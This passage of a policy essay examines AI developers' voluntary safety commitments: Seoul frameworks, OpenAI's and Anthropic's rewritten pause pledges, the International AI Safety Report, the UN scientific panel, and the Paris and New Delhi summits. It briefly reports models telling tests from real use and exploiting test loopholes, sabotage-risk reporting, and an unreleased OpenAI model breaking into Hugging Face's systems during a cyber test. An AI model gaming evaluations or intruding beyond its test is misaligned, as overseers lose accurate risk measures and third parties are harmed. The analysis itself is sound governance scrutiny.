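Small differences in these grades probably mean little. The experts chose their own weights, and their individual grades are confidential. Zhipu has no framework but scored above Mistral because its rating largely reflects Chinese regulation, as the Future of Life Institute acknowledges. Signing the Seoul text also seems a poor guide to quality, since the signatories' grades range from B− to F.

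The specific criticisms are more useful, and several concern the promise to stop. The institute found no procedure at xAI that connects crossing a threshold to a decision about deployment. It was unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the executives. OpenAI's leaders can overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group. The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, with some of them citing competitors.

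### OpenAI's clause about rivals

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and self-improvement abilities and sets two thresholds for each. A model that reaches "High" needs sufficient safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical" needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

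In the new version, OpenAI also wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It set four conditions: it would first confirm rigorously that the risk landscape had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the other developer's.

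A reasonable argument for such a clause is that if anybody can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, strict safeguards on OpenAI's own model prevent little harm and mostly send customers elsewhere. But every developer can reason the same way. The least careful company then sets the standard for the others, each of which can truthfully claim that its own contribution to the danger is small. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and a statement on it from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute.

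Other objections concerned the thresholds. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted online, called the High threshold for cyberattacks vague and warned that it might require a model to automate attacks, when a model might greatly help human hackers well before that. The critique also said it was very unclear how much assurance OpenAI would need that its safeguards against misuse worked.

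OpenAI did not break the Seoul commitments by adding the clause, since it published the change and the commitments allow frameworks to evolve. Using the clause could break them, because the Seoul thresholds concern the risk "posed by a model or system", and a rival's recklessness does not make OpenAI's model any less dangerous. If OpenAI relaxed its safeguards and the model's own risk rose above the threshold, OpenAI would be in breach on the narrow reading, even if total risk worldwide had hardly changed. OpenAI promised to announce any adjustment, so the public would find out.

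### Google and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 but did not publish its model card, a summary of the model's tests and limits, until about three weeks later. In August sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments over the delay. Google replied that it was honouring the commitments. It had said in the spring that it considered the first release experimental and that it had tested the model for safety beforehand.

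Google has the better case if the commitments are read literally. The first is to assess a model before deployment, and publishing a document late does not prove that the testing was late. Companies also agreed to report publicly on what their models can do, but the text sets no deadline for those reports.

Google's "experimental" label is a weaker defence. The Seoul text makes no exception for experimental releases, and people can misuse a model whatever its developer calls it. For three weeks, outsiders also could not tell whether Google had done the assessment it had promised. Google used the latitude in the text, which somewhat reduced the transparency that the third outcome was supposed to bring. A requirement to publish on the day of release would have settled the argument.

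### What became of Anthropic's promise to pause

From 2023, Anthropic described its policy as a public promise not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This was close to the Seoul promise, and version 2.2 noted that the policy helped satisfy the Seoul commitments.

Anthropic's commitment was never quite unconditional. Williams and Freund trace its exception for rivals back to the first version of the policy, where it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless bad actor on the way to causing a catastrophe. Anthropic broadened the exception in October 2024, six months before OpenAI added its clause. A new footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press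 the US government to act.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, replaced this arrangement on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what others do, such as maintaining its ASL-3 protections, from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do, such as having security strong enough to resist most state hackers. Anthropic supports the industry-wide measures but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Version 3.0 also omits the earlier sentence about satisfying the Seoul commitments.

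Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, which the policy defined as one that could compress two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay for as long as it has a significant lead. It will also delay if there is strong evidence that all competitors with such a model have the danger under control and Anthropic needs to catch up with them.

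Neither situation covers a close race against a careless rival, which Anthropic gave as its reason for the rewrite and called likely enough to prepare for. Its promise to delay therefore does not apply when a pause would hurt it most. Under the new policy, Anthropic can find that the risk from the industry's models is high and still go ahead, partly because its own models add little to that risk. It must then explain the decision in a published Risk Report, with the approval of its board and of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company.

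An April update softened this slightly by stating explicitly that Anthropic could pause in other cases too. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" in such cases, but nobody could hold it to this statement of intent. The same version allows Anthropic to limit fully unredacted Risk Reports to about 200 employees, whereas previously all staff with regular clearance could read them.

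### The arguments about the rewrite

In its February announcement, Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, ambiguous test results made a weak public case for action by other companies and governments. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some of the higher safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a RAND report that described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

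Williams and Freund explain that the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so could mean very costly safeguards or a pause. Some circumstantial evidence supports this worry. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but wrote that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed that threshold and the duty to make a detailed case that the risks from a model that crossed it were acceptable. Anthropic had published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, and its new Risk Reports cover some of the same issues.

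Critics objected mainly to the breach of trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the abandoned commitments included one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, regards the earlier strategy of making specific commitments as a mistake. Mowshowitz points out that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when the company made those commitments.

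Williams and Freund's view was rather negative at first but became more positive. They think Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the escape clause when the time came, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the last option, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. The company did not lower any existing protections, and it now publishes a safety roadmap and reports on the overall risk from its models, including some used only internally. But Williams and Freund worry that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will copy the weaker promise without the added openness. They also think a company that blames a collective problem should push harder for the regulation that would solve it.

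Their preference for honesty is sensible advice for Anthropic in 2026, but it is less reassuring about voluntary commitments in general, because a promise does little to restrain a company that drops it once it becomes hard to keep.

This change is much harder to reconcile with the Seoul text than OpenAI's or Google's conduct. The fourth promise lets a company continue only if the risk from its model stays below its threshold, and Anthropic has reserved the right to continue even if the risk does not. Anthropic published its reasons, as the text requires, but only the first of the three, the ambiguity of the tests, relates to the evolving science that the text gives as the ground for changing course. The other two are about politics and competition. On the narrow reading, then, Anthropic withdrew from the promise to stop. On the broad reading, it stayed within the text, but so would any signatory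 that abandoned any of the eight promises and explained why, which means the promise to stop was never firm.

### A pause at OpenAI

In August 2026 a threshold did have a visible effect. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model it was testing, had reached the Critical level. Another unreleased OpenAI model had meanwhile broken into Hugging Face's systems during an internal cyber test.

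On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was tightening the isolation of its research systems. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company had also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, while it strengthened its safeguards. This is close to what the fourth Seoul promise describes, and OpenAI did it without waiting for its rivals.

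It is unclear how much credit the framework deserves for the pause. The pause covered one training run and came after a break-in at another company, which would have been a strong reason to act even without a written policy. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was already rewriting the Preparedness Framework, so the company that might have reached the threshold was also setting the next one.

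## Developers and the International AI Safety Report

Under a safety framework, a company tests its own models and judges the results. Governments that want to know how dangerous those models are need someone else to review the evidence, and the International AI Safety Report is their main joint attempt to provide such a review. It summarises research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses, and how well those risks can be managed. General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can perform a wide variety of tasks.

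The countries at the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023 agreed to support the report. The UK government commissioned it, and Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, has chaired every edition. An interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), was ready for the Seoul summit. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), came out in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. The second, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. Neither full edition recommends policies or imposes obligations on companies or governments.

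Bengio, two lead writers and the heads of the chapters led a team of more than 30 people for the 2026 edition, which covers evidence published before December 2025. Outside specialists commented on early drafts. The team then sent a combined draft to an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by governments and international organisations, to a group of senior researchers, and to reviewers from companies and civil society. The writers adopted their comments "where appropriate".

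Staff at the UK AI Security Institute and at Mila, the Quebec AI institute to which Bengio belongs, run the secretariat. The British government also holds the copyright. But Bengio wrote in his foreword that it had agreed to give the scientists complete independence.

### The companies that reviewed the drafts

The contributor lists name 14 industry reviewers for the 2025 edition and 18 for the 2026 edition. Most of them are not frontier developers.

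| Reviewers | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Zhipu | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Other signatories of the Seoul commitments | Cohere, G42, IBM | Cohere, G42, IBM, Naver |
| Other companies | Advai, Deloitte, Harmony Intelligence, Hugging Face, Lelapa AI, Shutterstock | Advai, Deloitte, Digital Umuganda, Domyn, Harmony Intelligence, Hugging Face, HumAIn, LG AI Research, Qhala |

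Each edition had five frontier developers among its reviewers. OpenAI joined for the second edition and Zhipu dropped out, which left no Chinese developer in the group. Amazon and xAI reviewed neither edition, although both had signed the Seoul commitments.

These companies could comment on the text but had no vote or veto. The writers had "full discretion" over the content, and none listed a frontier developer as an affiliation. Pascale Fung, a senior adviser to the 2025 edition, joined Meta after her work on the report, according to the contributor list. The report still has some ties to industry. Japan nominated someone from Sony to the advisory panel, and one of the 2026 writers works for Apollo Research, a third-party evaluator. Such evaluators depend on developers for access to unreleased models.

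The acknowledgements do not record what each company asked the writers to change, or whether the writers agreed, so it is hard to tell how much the companies' comments mattered. The 2026 edition also lists about 70 informal reviewers without naming their employers, so a count of companies may understate how many people from industry read the drafts. About 30 civil society organisations reviewed the same edition, so the companies were not the only outsiders who could object.

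### Evidence from the companies

The companies probably influence the report more through their research than through their comments. The 2026 edition puts an asterisk beside a reference if a for-profit AI company published it, or if more than half of its authors work for such companies. Of the first 85 references, 40 have an asterisk. That count exaggerates the companies' share, because the first 40 references mostly identify the models in a table of examples, and the obvious source on Gemini 3 Pro, for example, is Google. Of the next 45 references, nine (a fifth) have an asterisk.

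But not all industry research is marked with an asterisk. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most of today's leading models, has no asterisk, even though most of its authors worked at Google.

Industry's share is much higher on the companies' own conduct. The 2026 edition compares twelve safety frameworks and cites the company's own documents for each. There is no better source for what a framework contains. It is more worrying that the companies also supply much of the evidence on how they apply their frameworks.

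One of the report's most prominent findings depends on such evidence. Bengio and colleagues list among the year's main developments that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards, because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The finding appears again in the executive summary and in the chapter on risk management, where it has three references, all with asterisks. Two are OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 and Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. A system card, like a model card, is the developer's own account, so the report is summarising what the companies disclosed about their own tests.

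The finding may still be right. Extra safeguards cost money and inconvenience customers, so a company has little reason to invent a danger, although an alarming result can also be good advertising for a model's capabilities. A system card would be weaker evidence that a model was harmless, because the company would profit if people believed it. Readers also cannot see which tests the company ran but left out of the card.

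Companies also decide when evidence becomes available. Work on the 2025 edition ended on 5 December 2024. Before it was published, OpenAI shared early test results for its o3 model, which did far better than earlier models on some of the hardest tests of programming and reasoning. Bengio wrote in a note added at the front of the report that one of these results had recently seemed out of reach to many experts, including him. Information about how o3 performed in real use was not yet public. The report's 96 contributors had spent months assessing the state of AI, and OpenAI's announcement made part of their assessment out of date before publication.

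### The 2026 edition on safety frameworks

The 2026 edition describes safety frameworks as the most detailed form of voluntary risk management that organisations now use. It reports that industry's commitments expanded, with twelve companies publishing or updating a framework in 2025, but calls the frameworks' effectiveness uncertain.

Outsiders have done little to assess whether companies follow their frameworks. Bengio and colleagues attribute this partly to how recent most frameworks are, but also to scarce public information and the lack of standardised external audits. Before a model is released, there is no established way to check the developer's decision that a risk is acceptable. AI frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical limits on risk used in aviation and nuclear power.

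A company could follow its framework and still miss a danger, because models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests. A threshold is of little use if tests place a model below it when the model's real abilities are above it.

Bengio and colleagues found too little evidence to judge whether the frameworks work, and they thought it too early to assess the new laws in Europe and California. Their conclusion is reasonable, but governments still face what the report calls an "evidence dilemma", because early action may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for better evidence leaves people exposed to harm.

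Annual editions can also go out of date quickly as companies revise their policies. The comparison of frameworks describes version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced later the same month.

### The governments behind each edition

Thirty countries nominated members of the advisory panel for the 2025 edition, as did the European Union, the UN and the OECD. The United States nominated Saif Khan of the US Department of Commerce, and China nominated Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

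For the 2026 edition the number of countries fell to 29, with only the United States missing. Bengio confirmed that the US government had declined to back the report. The decision may have come late, because *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a November 2025 update on safeguards and risk management, still described a panel with representatives from 30 countries.

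A government that backs the report commits to very little. Its nominee to the panel gives technical feedback, but the report does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it, so a country could disagree with the whole report and remain in good standing.

The American absence still matters because most frontier developers are American. All five frontier developers that reviewed the 2026 edition are American companies or belong to one, so they took part in a process that their own government no longer supported. China remained on the government panel, but none of its developers reviewed the text. The report is a shared account of the evidence, but neither of the two leading AI powers had both its government and its companies involved in the latest edition.

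### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created a second scientific body in 2025, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its remit is much wider than the Safety Report's and includes jobs, human rights, child safety and the environment, but the Assembly excluded military uses. In February 2026, member states appointed 40 experts from the Secretary-General's shortlist to three-year terms. The experts elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, as co-chairs.

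The panel first met in March and released a preliminary report on 1 July, after a three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings. Bengio warned at the release that science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities increased, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) was blunter about voluntary measures than the Safety Report. It counted over 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to companies' codes of ethics, and found that they were concentrated at the corporate level and rarely measured their real-world effects. Some had no means of measurement, and others measured only inputs. The panel warned that governance could become "symbolic" as a result. It also found that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer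 goodwill", because government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share.

The UN panel's view is not fully independent of the Safety Report. The panel cites the 2026 Safety Report for several of these points, including the one about goodwill, and Bengio led both projects. Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist from India, sits on both panels. Amandeep Singh Gill, who coordinates the UN panel's secretariat, was the UN's nominee to the advisory panel for the 2025 Safety Report. The overlap is understandable in a field with few experts, but bodies that share people and sources can also share mistakes.

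The UN panel also depends on company documents. It writes that developers have begun to restrict models that exceed risk thresholds the developers set themselves, and that these thresholds lack standardised evaluation or external verification. It cites six sources for these two statements, three from Anthropic, two from Google DeepMind and one from OpenAI.

### Rules on conflicts of interest

Members of the UN panel serve in a personal capacity. Each has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source, and all must follow UN rules on experts' conduct. The preliminary report names the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund as the panel's donors. It lists the members by country but does not name their employers.

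A week after the report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden argued in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026) that this was not enough. Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. They object that the report contains no declarations of the members' interests and does not specify how much each donor gave or on what conditions. They stress that these omissions are not evidence that anybody has captured the panel. But a promise to refuse instructions does not cover a member who owns shares in an AI company or hopes to work for one, and who could favour it without being told to.

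Other scientific bodies use different rules, which Tucker and colleagues compare:

| Body | How it handles experts' interests |
|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | Puts each expert's disclosure form in a searchable public database |
| World Health Organization | Discloses experts' interests before meetings and reports |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Collects confidential disclosures, which a standing committee reviews |

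They recommend the most open model for the UN panel, together with a permanent committee that could require members to step aside from particular questions. This seems proportionate, because the panel advises 193 governments on an industry that employs or funds many of the people qualified to assess it, and a public form is a small burden.

Tucker and colleagues also accuse the panel of inconsistency, because it criticises companies for assessing themselves and then relies on evidence produced by developers or people close to them. One of their examples is METR's estimate of how fast the length of tasks that AI agents can complete is doubling, but this example is rather weak because METR is not a developer. The general complaint still holds, and it applies to the Safety Report as well. The Safety Report at least marks industry sources with asterisks, which the UN panel's reference list does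 not.

Independence from governments is a separate problem. Governments approve the climate panel's summaries line by line, which gives them ownership of the findings but also a chance to weaken them. The Safety Report's writers do not have to accept such edits. Tucker and colleagues found it unclear whether states can similarly filter the UN panel's work, although the panel says it had full discretion over what to include.

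### Companies and the Global Dialogue

The panel's report served as scientific background for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Brookings noted that the UN convened all 193 member states there. There is little public record of the companies' role in the Dialogue.

The panel called structured dialogue between frontier developers, states and scientists "critical". Such conversations already take place at summits, in standards bodies and through the Frontier Model Forum, but the panel found each venue partial and ad hoc. It suggested a permanent UN platform, open to all countries, as one promising option. That would give many smaller states regular contact with companies whose models they use but cannot inspect.

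The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can recommend a platform, but it cannot require companies to take part in one. Its mandate is to be relevant to policy without prescribing it, so nobody is obliged to act on its report, as with the Safety Report. The panel's next annual report will inform a second Dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to the UN's page on the panel's *Preliminary Report*.

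### How close should the companies be?

The main argument for including developers is that they have much of the important data about their models, and it is not public. Private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, according to the UN panel. A developer knows how it trained a model, what its unpublished tests found and how people use the model after release. Scientists who refused to deal with developers would know less about the most capable systems and probably make more mistakes about them. Bengio thanked the industry and civil society reviewers of the 2025 edition for feedback that made it more comprehensive.

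The argument for keeping developers at a distance from the report is that they have a great deal to lose from some findings. If a scientific report established that current safeguards do not work, governments might regulate the companies or customers might leave. A company can protect itself without lying by publishing the reassuring tests, withholding the others, and suggesting cautious wording wherever the evidence is mixed.

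The Safety Report lets companies comment but not write, which seems about the right compromise. A developer can point out that the writers have misread its system card, and the writers can ignore a comment that only objects to their conclusion. This arrangement would be easier to trust if the comments and the writers' replies were public. Tucker and colleagues ask the UN panel to publish its responses to expert feedback, and the Safety Report could publish its responses too.

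Removing the companies from the list of reviewers would do much less for the report's independence than it might appear, because the writers would still depend on the same company documents and have no power to demand anything else. The UN panel contrasts AI with medicines and aircraft, for which rigorous, independent assessment is standard. A scientific panel can point out missing test results, but only a government can make a company hand them over. So far, governments have obtained most of their access to models by agreement.

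## Developers at the Paris and New Delhi summits

The Seoul commitments were about safety largely because the summit's hosts had asked for safety promises. France hosted the next summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair, and chose a much wider agenda that included jobs, energy use, market concentration and access to AI in poorer countries. India widened the agenda further when it hosted the fourth summit in New Delhi a year later. Developers took part in both summits, and their promises changed with the agenda.

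### Safety in the summit texts

Safety appears in only one of the Paris statement's six priorities, that AI should be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". The Seoul signatories had promised to publish their safety frameworks by the summit. The statement does not record which of them had done so, though it would have been a natural place for that. In the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), the governments praise the earlier summits and "note the voluntary commitments launched there".

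Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India, counted the references to AI safety in each summit's main declaration:

| Summit | Countries that endorsed the declaration | References to safety |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 28 | 15 |
| Seoul, 2024 (leaders' declaration) | 10 | 14 |
| Paris, 2025 | 58 | 6 |
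| New Delhi, 2026 | 87 to 92, by different counts | 0 |

This is a crude measure. The Paris figure evidently counts every "safe" and "safety", because the phrase "AI safety" occurs only twice, both times in the sentence praising Bletchley Park and Seoul. Governments can also address a danger under another name. Days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, but the institute continued to test models. The New Delhi declaration, however, contains little about danger under any name. Its passage on "Secure and Trusted AI" is three sentences long, and the measures it endorses include "industry-led voluntary measures".

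### Why Britain and the United States stayed out in Paris

China, India and most of the European Union's members signed the Paris statement, but the United States and Britain, which had the most developed AI safety institutes, did not. A spokesperson for the British prime minister told Reuters that Britain would sign only what was in its national interest. According to Singh and colleagues, the British government also complained that the text was unclear about global governance and did not go far enough on national security.

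The United States gave no immediate reason, but Vice President J.D. Vance's speech at the summit suggested one. He complained of "hand-wringing about safety" and warned that excessive European regulation could hold back innovation. The British and American objections were therefore nearly opposite, and rewriting the text to satisfy Britain might well have moved it further from what the United States wanted.

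Britain's explanation is probably incomplete, because a year later Britain endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which does not mention national security. By then the United States was willing to sign too.

### What the developers did in Paris

Seven technology companies helped to prepare the Paris summit as members of its working group on AI governance, alongside 29 states, six international organisations and ten civil society groups. The group met for seven months to look for points of consensus, according to its co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*.

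The companies' announcements fitted the new agenda. Leading firms joined a coalition for sustainable AI, as The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, used the summit to launch a voluntary system for developers to report how they manage risks. The companies made no new joint promise on safety to follow the one from Seoul.

Anthropic thanked the French government but publicly called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity". It wanted three subjects at the top of the next agenda: keeping democracies ahead in AI, the technology's security risks, and its effects on the economy. Anthropic thought that AI systems might match "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2026 or 2027, and would almost certainly do so by 2030, so it considered diplomacy much too slow. It welcomed the safety commitments from over 16 companies but wanted governments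 to enforce the transparency of companies' safety plans. It also wanted governments to help measure risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, with third-party evaluators taking part.

Anthropic deserves some credit for asking for enforcement, although the rule it requested would have required little change on its part. It already published its safety plan, so requiring other developers to do the same would have burdened its rivals more.

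Anthropic's first subject, keeping democracies ahead of authoritarian states, is also hard to combine with its second, shared dangers. China had attended Bletchley Park and signed the Paris statement, but a summit organised around the first subject would have given China little reason to come back and discuss the second.

### The two New Delhi commitments

The AI Impact Summit ran from 16 to 20 February 2026. On the 19th, India's minister for electronics and information technology, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the two New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* (2026) quotes his wording.

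The first is "advancing understanding of real-world AI usage through anonymised and aggregated insights". In practice, companies are to publish statistics on how people use their systems, without identifying anybody, so that governments can see what AI is doing to jobs, skills and productivity. They can publish these directly or through international collaborations, according to Kumar (2026), in *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework?*

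The second is to strengthen the testing of AI systems across languages and cultures, especially in the Global South. Most models work best in English. The companies agreed to work together on tests for languages that current tests neglect.

Vaishnaw named only the Indian participants in his speech and then called twelve executives to the stage by their first names, as the transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026) records. The fullest list comes from a consultancy. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026) names eleven companies:

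- Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, all of which had signed the Seoul commitments
- BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket, from India

Singh and colleagues give the total as thirteen. The eleven names do not include xAI, Mistral or any Chinese developer, although Mistral's chief executive gave a keynote speech at the summit.

### How exact the promises are, and who checks them

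The commitment on usage data is easier to check than most promises of this kind because it has a deadline. The Asia Group reports that companies are to publish by the next summit, so anyone will be able to see which of them have published data. Whether they have published enough will be harder to judge, because the announcement did not specify how often the figures should appear or whether they should cover individual countries and occupations. A company could release a favorable chart of how many people use its chatbot for homework and reasonably claim to have complied.

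The commitment on languages is looser. Companies keep "flexibility in choice of tools and evaluation methodologies", according to Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments*. The minister set no minimum number of languages and no performance standard for models, and he did not ask companies to hold back models that do badly. A company can therefore still sell a model in Chennai that gives poor medical advice in Tamil.

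Developers' freedom to choose their own tests matters because many available tests are poor. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) cites a Microsoft Research survey which found that some languages with millions of speakers appear in only one benchmark, or standard test. Developers often translate tests from English, and the translations can miss what local users need to know. For example, tuberculosis is much more common in India than in most Western countries, so a health test translated from English may contain few of the questions that Indian patients would ask.

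Bhatia and colleagues nevertheless welcome the commitment as the first of its kind and credit it to years of work by researchers and campaigners. They fear it could become box-checking, and ask for independent evaluation and for companies to publish their own results regularly. They also object to access schemes in which a company chooses its evaluators.

No outside body judges whether companies meet either commitment, and Vaishnaw announced no penalty for a company that publishes nothing. The Asia Group expects companies to report progress through existing channels such as the OECD's reporting system, which is also voluntary and relies on what companies disclose. The OECD was already preparing a second version of that system in March 2026 (*Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework*, 2026).

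### Work that was already under way

Some signatories were already doing what they promised. Anthropic's *India Country Brief* (2026) came out on 16 February, three days before the announcement. It drew on about a million conversations with Claude from November 2025 and found that India accounted for 5.8% of use worldwide, second only to the United States. This is the kind of information the first commitment covers, and Anthropic had been publishing it since the week of the Paris summit, when it launched its Economic Index.

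Microsoft set out similar work on 17 February. In *We need to act with urgency to address the growing AI divide*, Smith and Crampton (2026) reported that people in the Global North use AI at roughly twice the rate of those in the Global South. Microsoft was also preparing to supply data from its developer services to an AI adoption index that the World Bank is building.

Microsoft was helping to extend AILuminate, a benchmark for AI safety, with a pilot set of 7,000 prompts in Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Japanese and Korean. Its researchers were also working with Karya and the Collective Intelligence Project on tests that reflect how people in India use AI. Anthropic was working with the same two organisations on tests of farming and legal tasks.

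Anthropic and Microsoft could probably do much of what they promised by carrying on as before. The commitments may have more effect on signatories that have published less, and a public deadline makes it slightly more embarrassing for any signatory to stop publishing. No company is late yet, because the usage data is not due until June 2027.

AILuminate also shows that testing in other languages can be safety work. A safeguard is weak if it blocks a dangerous request in English but misses the same request in Hindi. The New Delhi commitment allows companies to test for this weakness, or to test only how accurately their models translate everyday text.

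### A declaration almost everyone could sign

The governments' declaration appeared two days after the companies' commitments. The copy from the Embassy of India in Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), lists 87 countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund. The countries include the United States, China, Britain and Russia, a combination that no earlier summit had achieved.

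The declaration's wording helps to explain this. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times, and its signatories mostly "take note of" or "recognize" projects, such as a charter on access to AI resources and a library of successful uses of AI. GDN Online reported that the declaration contained no concrete commitments. The Asia Group says the non-binding terms lowered the barriers to joining.

Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that the American signature might show some openness to voluntary cooperation, even though Washington rejects global governance of AI. That is possible, but the signature is weak evidence for it, because the Trump administration gave up little by signing a declaration that did not require the United States to change anything.

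### Did the summits give up their purpose?

Mark Brakel, policy director of the Future of Life Institute, told Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, that people had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors with greater urgency than ever, but that these risks "didn't make it to the official outcome". The Safety Report was available to delegates, and Bengio presented it in New Delhi, but governments reached no agreement on the dangers it described.

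Commerce took up much of the New Delhi summit. Microsoft announced that it was on course to invest $50 billion across the Global South by 2030. OpenAI became the first customer of a new Indian data centre business, and Anthropic opened an office in Bengaluru. India expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology over two years. A government expecting that much investment has a reason not to press developers for commitments that might slow them down, and the two commitments India did obtain are also useful for selling AI there.

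One argument for the change is that it included groups that had been missing before. The Bletchley Park and Seoul texts dealt mainly with the most advanced models. Singh and colleagues argue that New Delhi gave weight to other questions, such as who controls the computing power and whether AI works for people who do not speak English. Bangladesh, Bolivia and Ethiopia endorsed the New Delhi declaration but had not signed in Paris. But Nigeria and South Africa, which signed in Paris, are absent from the embassy's list.

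Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about advanced AI, was more hopeful than Brakel. He told Nolan it was a good sign that there were any commitments at all, and he hoped they would start a process leading to binding international agreements.

The new countries and concerns were a real improvement, but India and France could have included them without dropping the old subject. Delegates could have discussed Tamil and also asked which companies had published safety frameworks. Countries without their own developers may need such checks even more, because they will use models they lack the resources to test. The working group on safe and trusted AI in New Delhi recognised this need when it proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared collection of testing tools for the Global South. The declaration includes a "Trusted AI Commons", which is apparently the same project with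 "safety" removed from the name.

Because of this change, nobody at the summits followed up on what the developers had promised in Seoul. Signing new commitments did not withdraw those promises, and individual executives still raised the subject of safety. Dario Amodei offered India help with safety evaluations in his New Delhi speech, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-Dario Amodei*. But of the three subjects his company had wanted at the top of the agenda, only the economic one appeared in the commitments it signed.

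### Geneva in 2027

Switzerland will host the fifth summit at the Palexpo centre in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists prosperity for all and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use" of AI as the two priorities. Safety is therefore back on the agenda in general terms, but the plans that Switzerland announced in August 2026 include no new safety commitments by developers and no review of the old ones.

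The organisers of the 2027 Geneva AI Summit plan a series of consultations beforehand, and Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN until 2025, will help to shape the summit. The Swiss Federal Council promises in *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) that sponsors' money will not influence the agenda or the political results. At a workshop described in Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship*, participants from governments, companies and civil society discussed which accountability mechanisms would make commitments meaningful.

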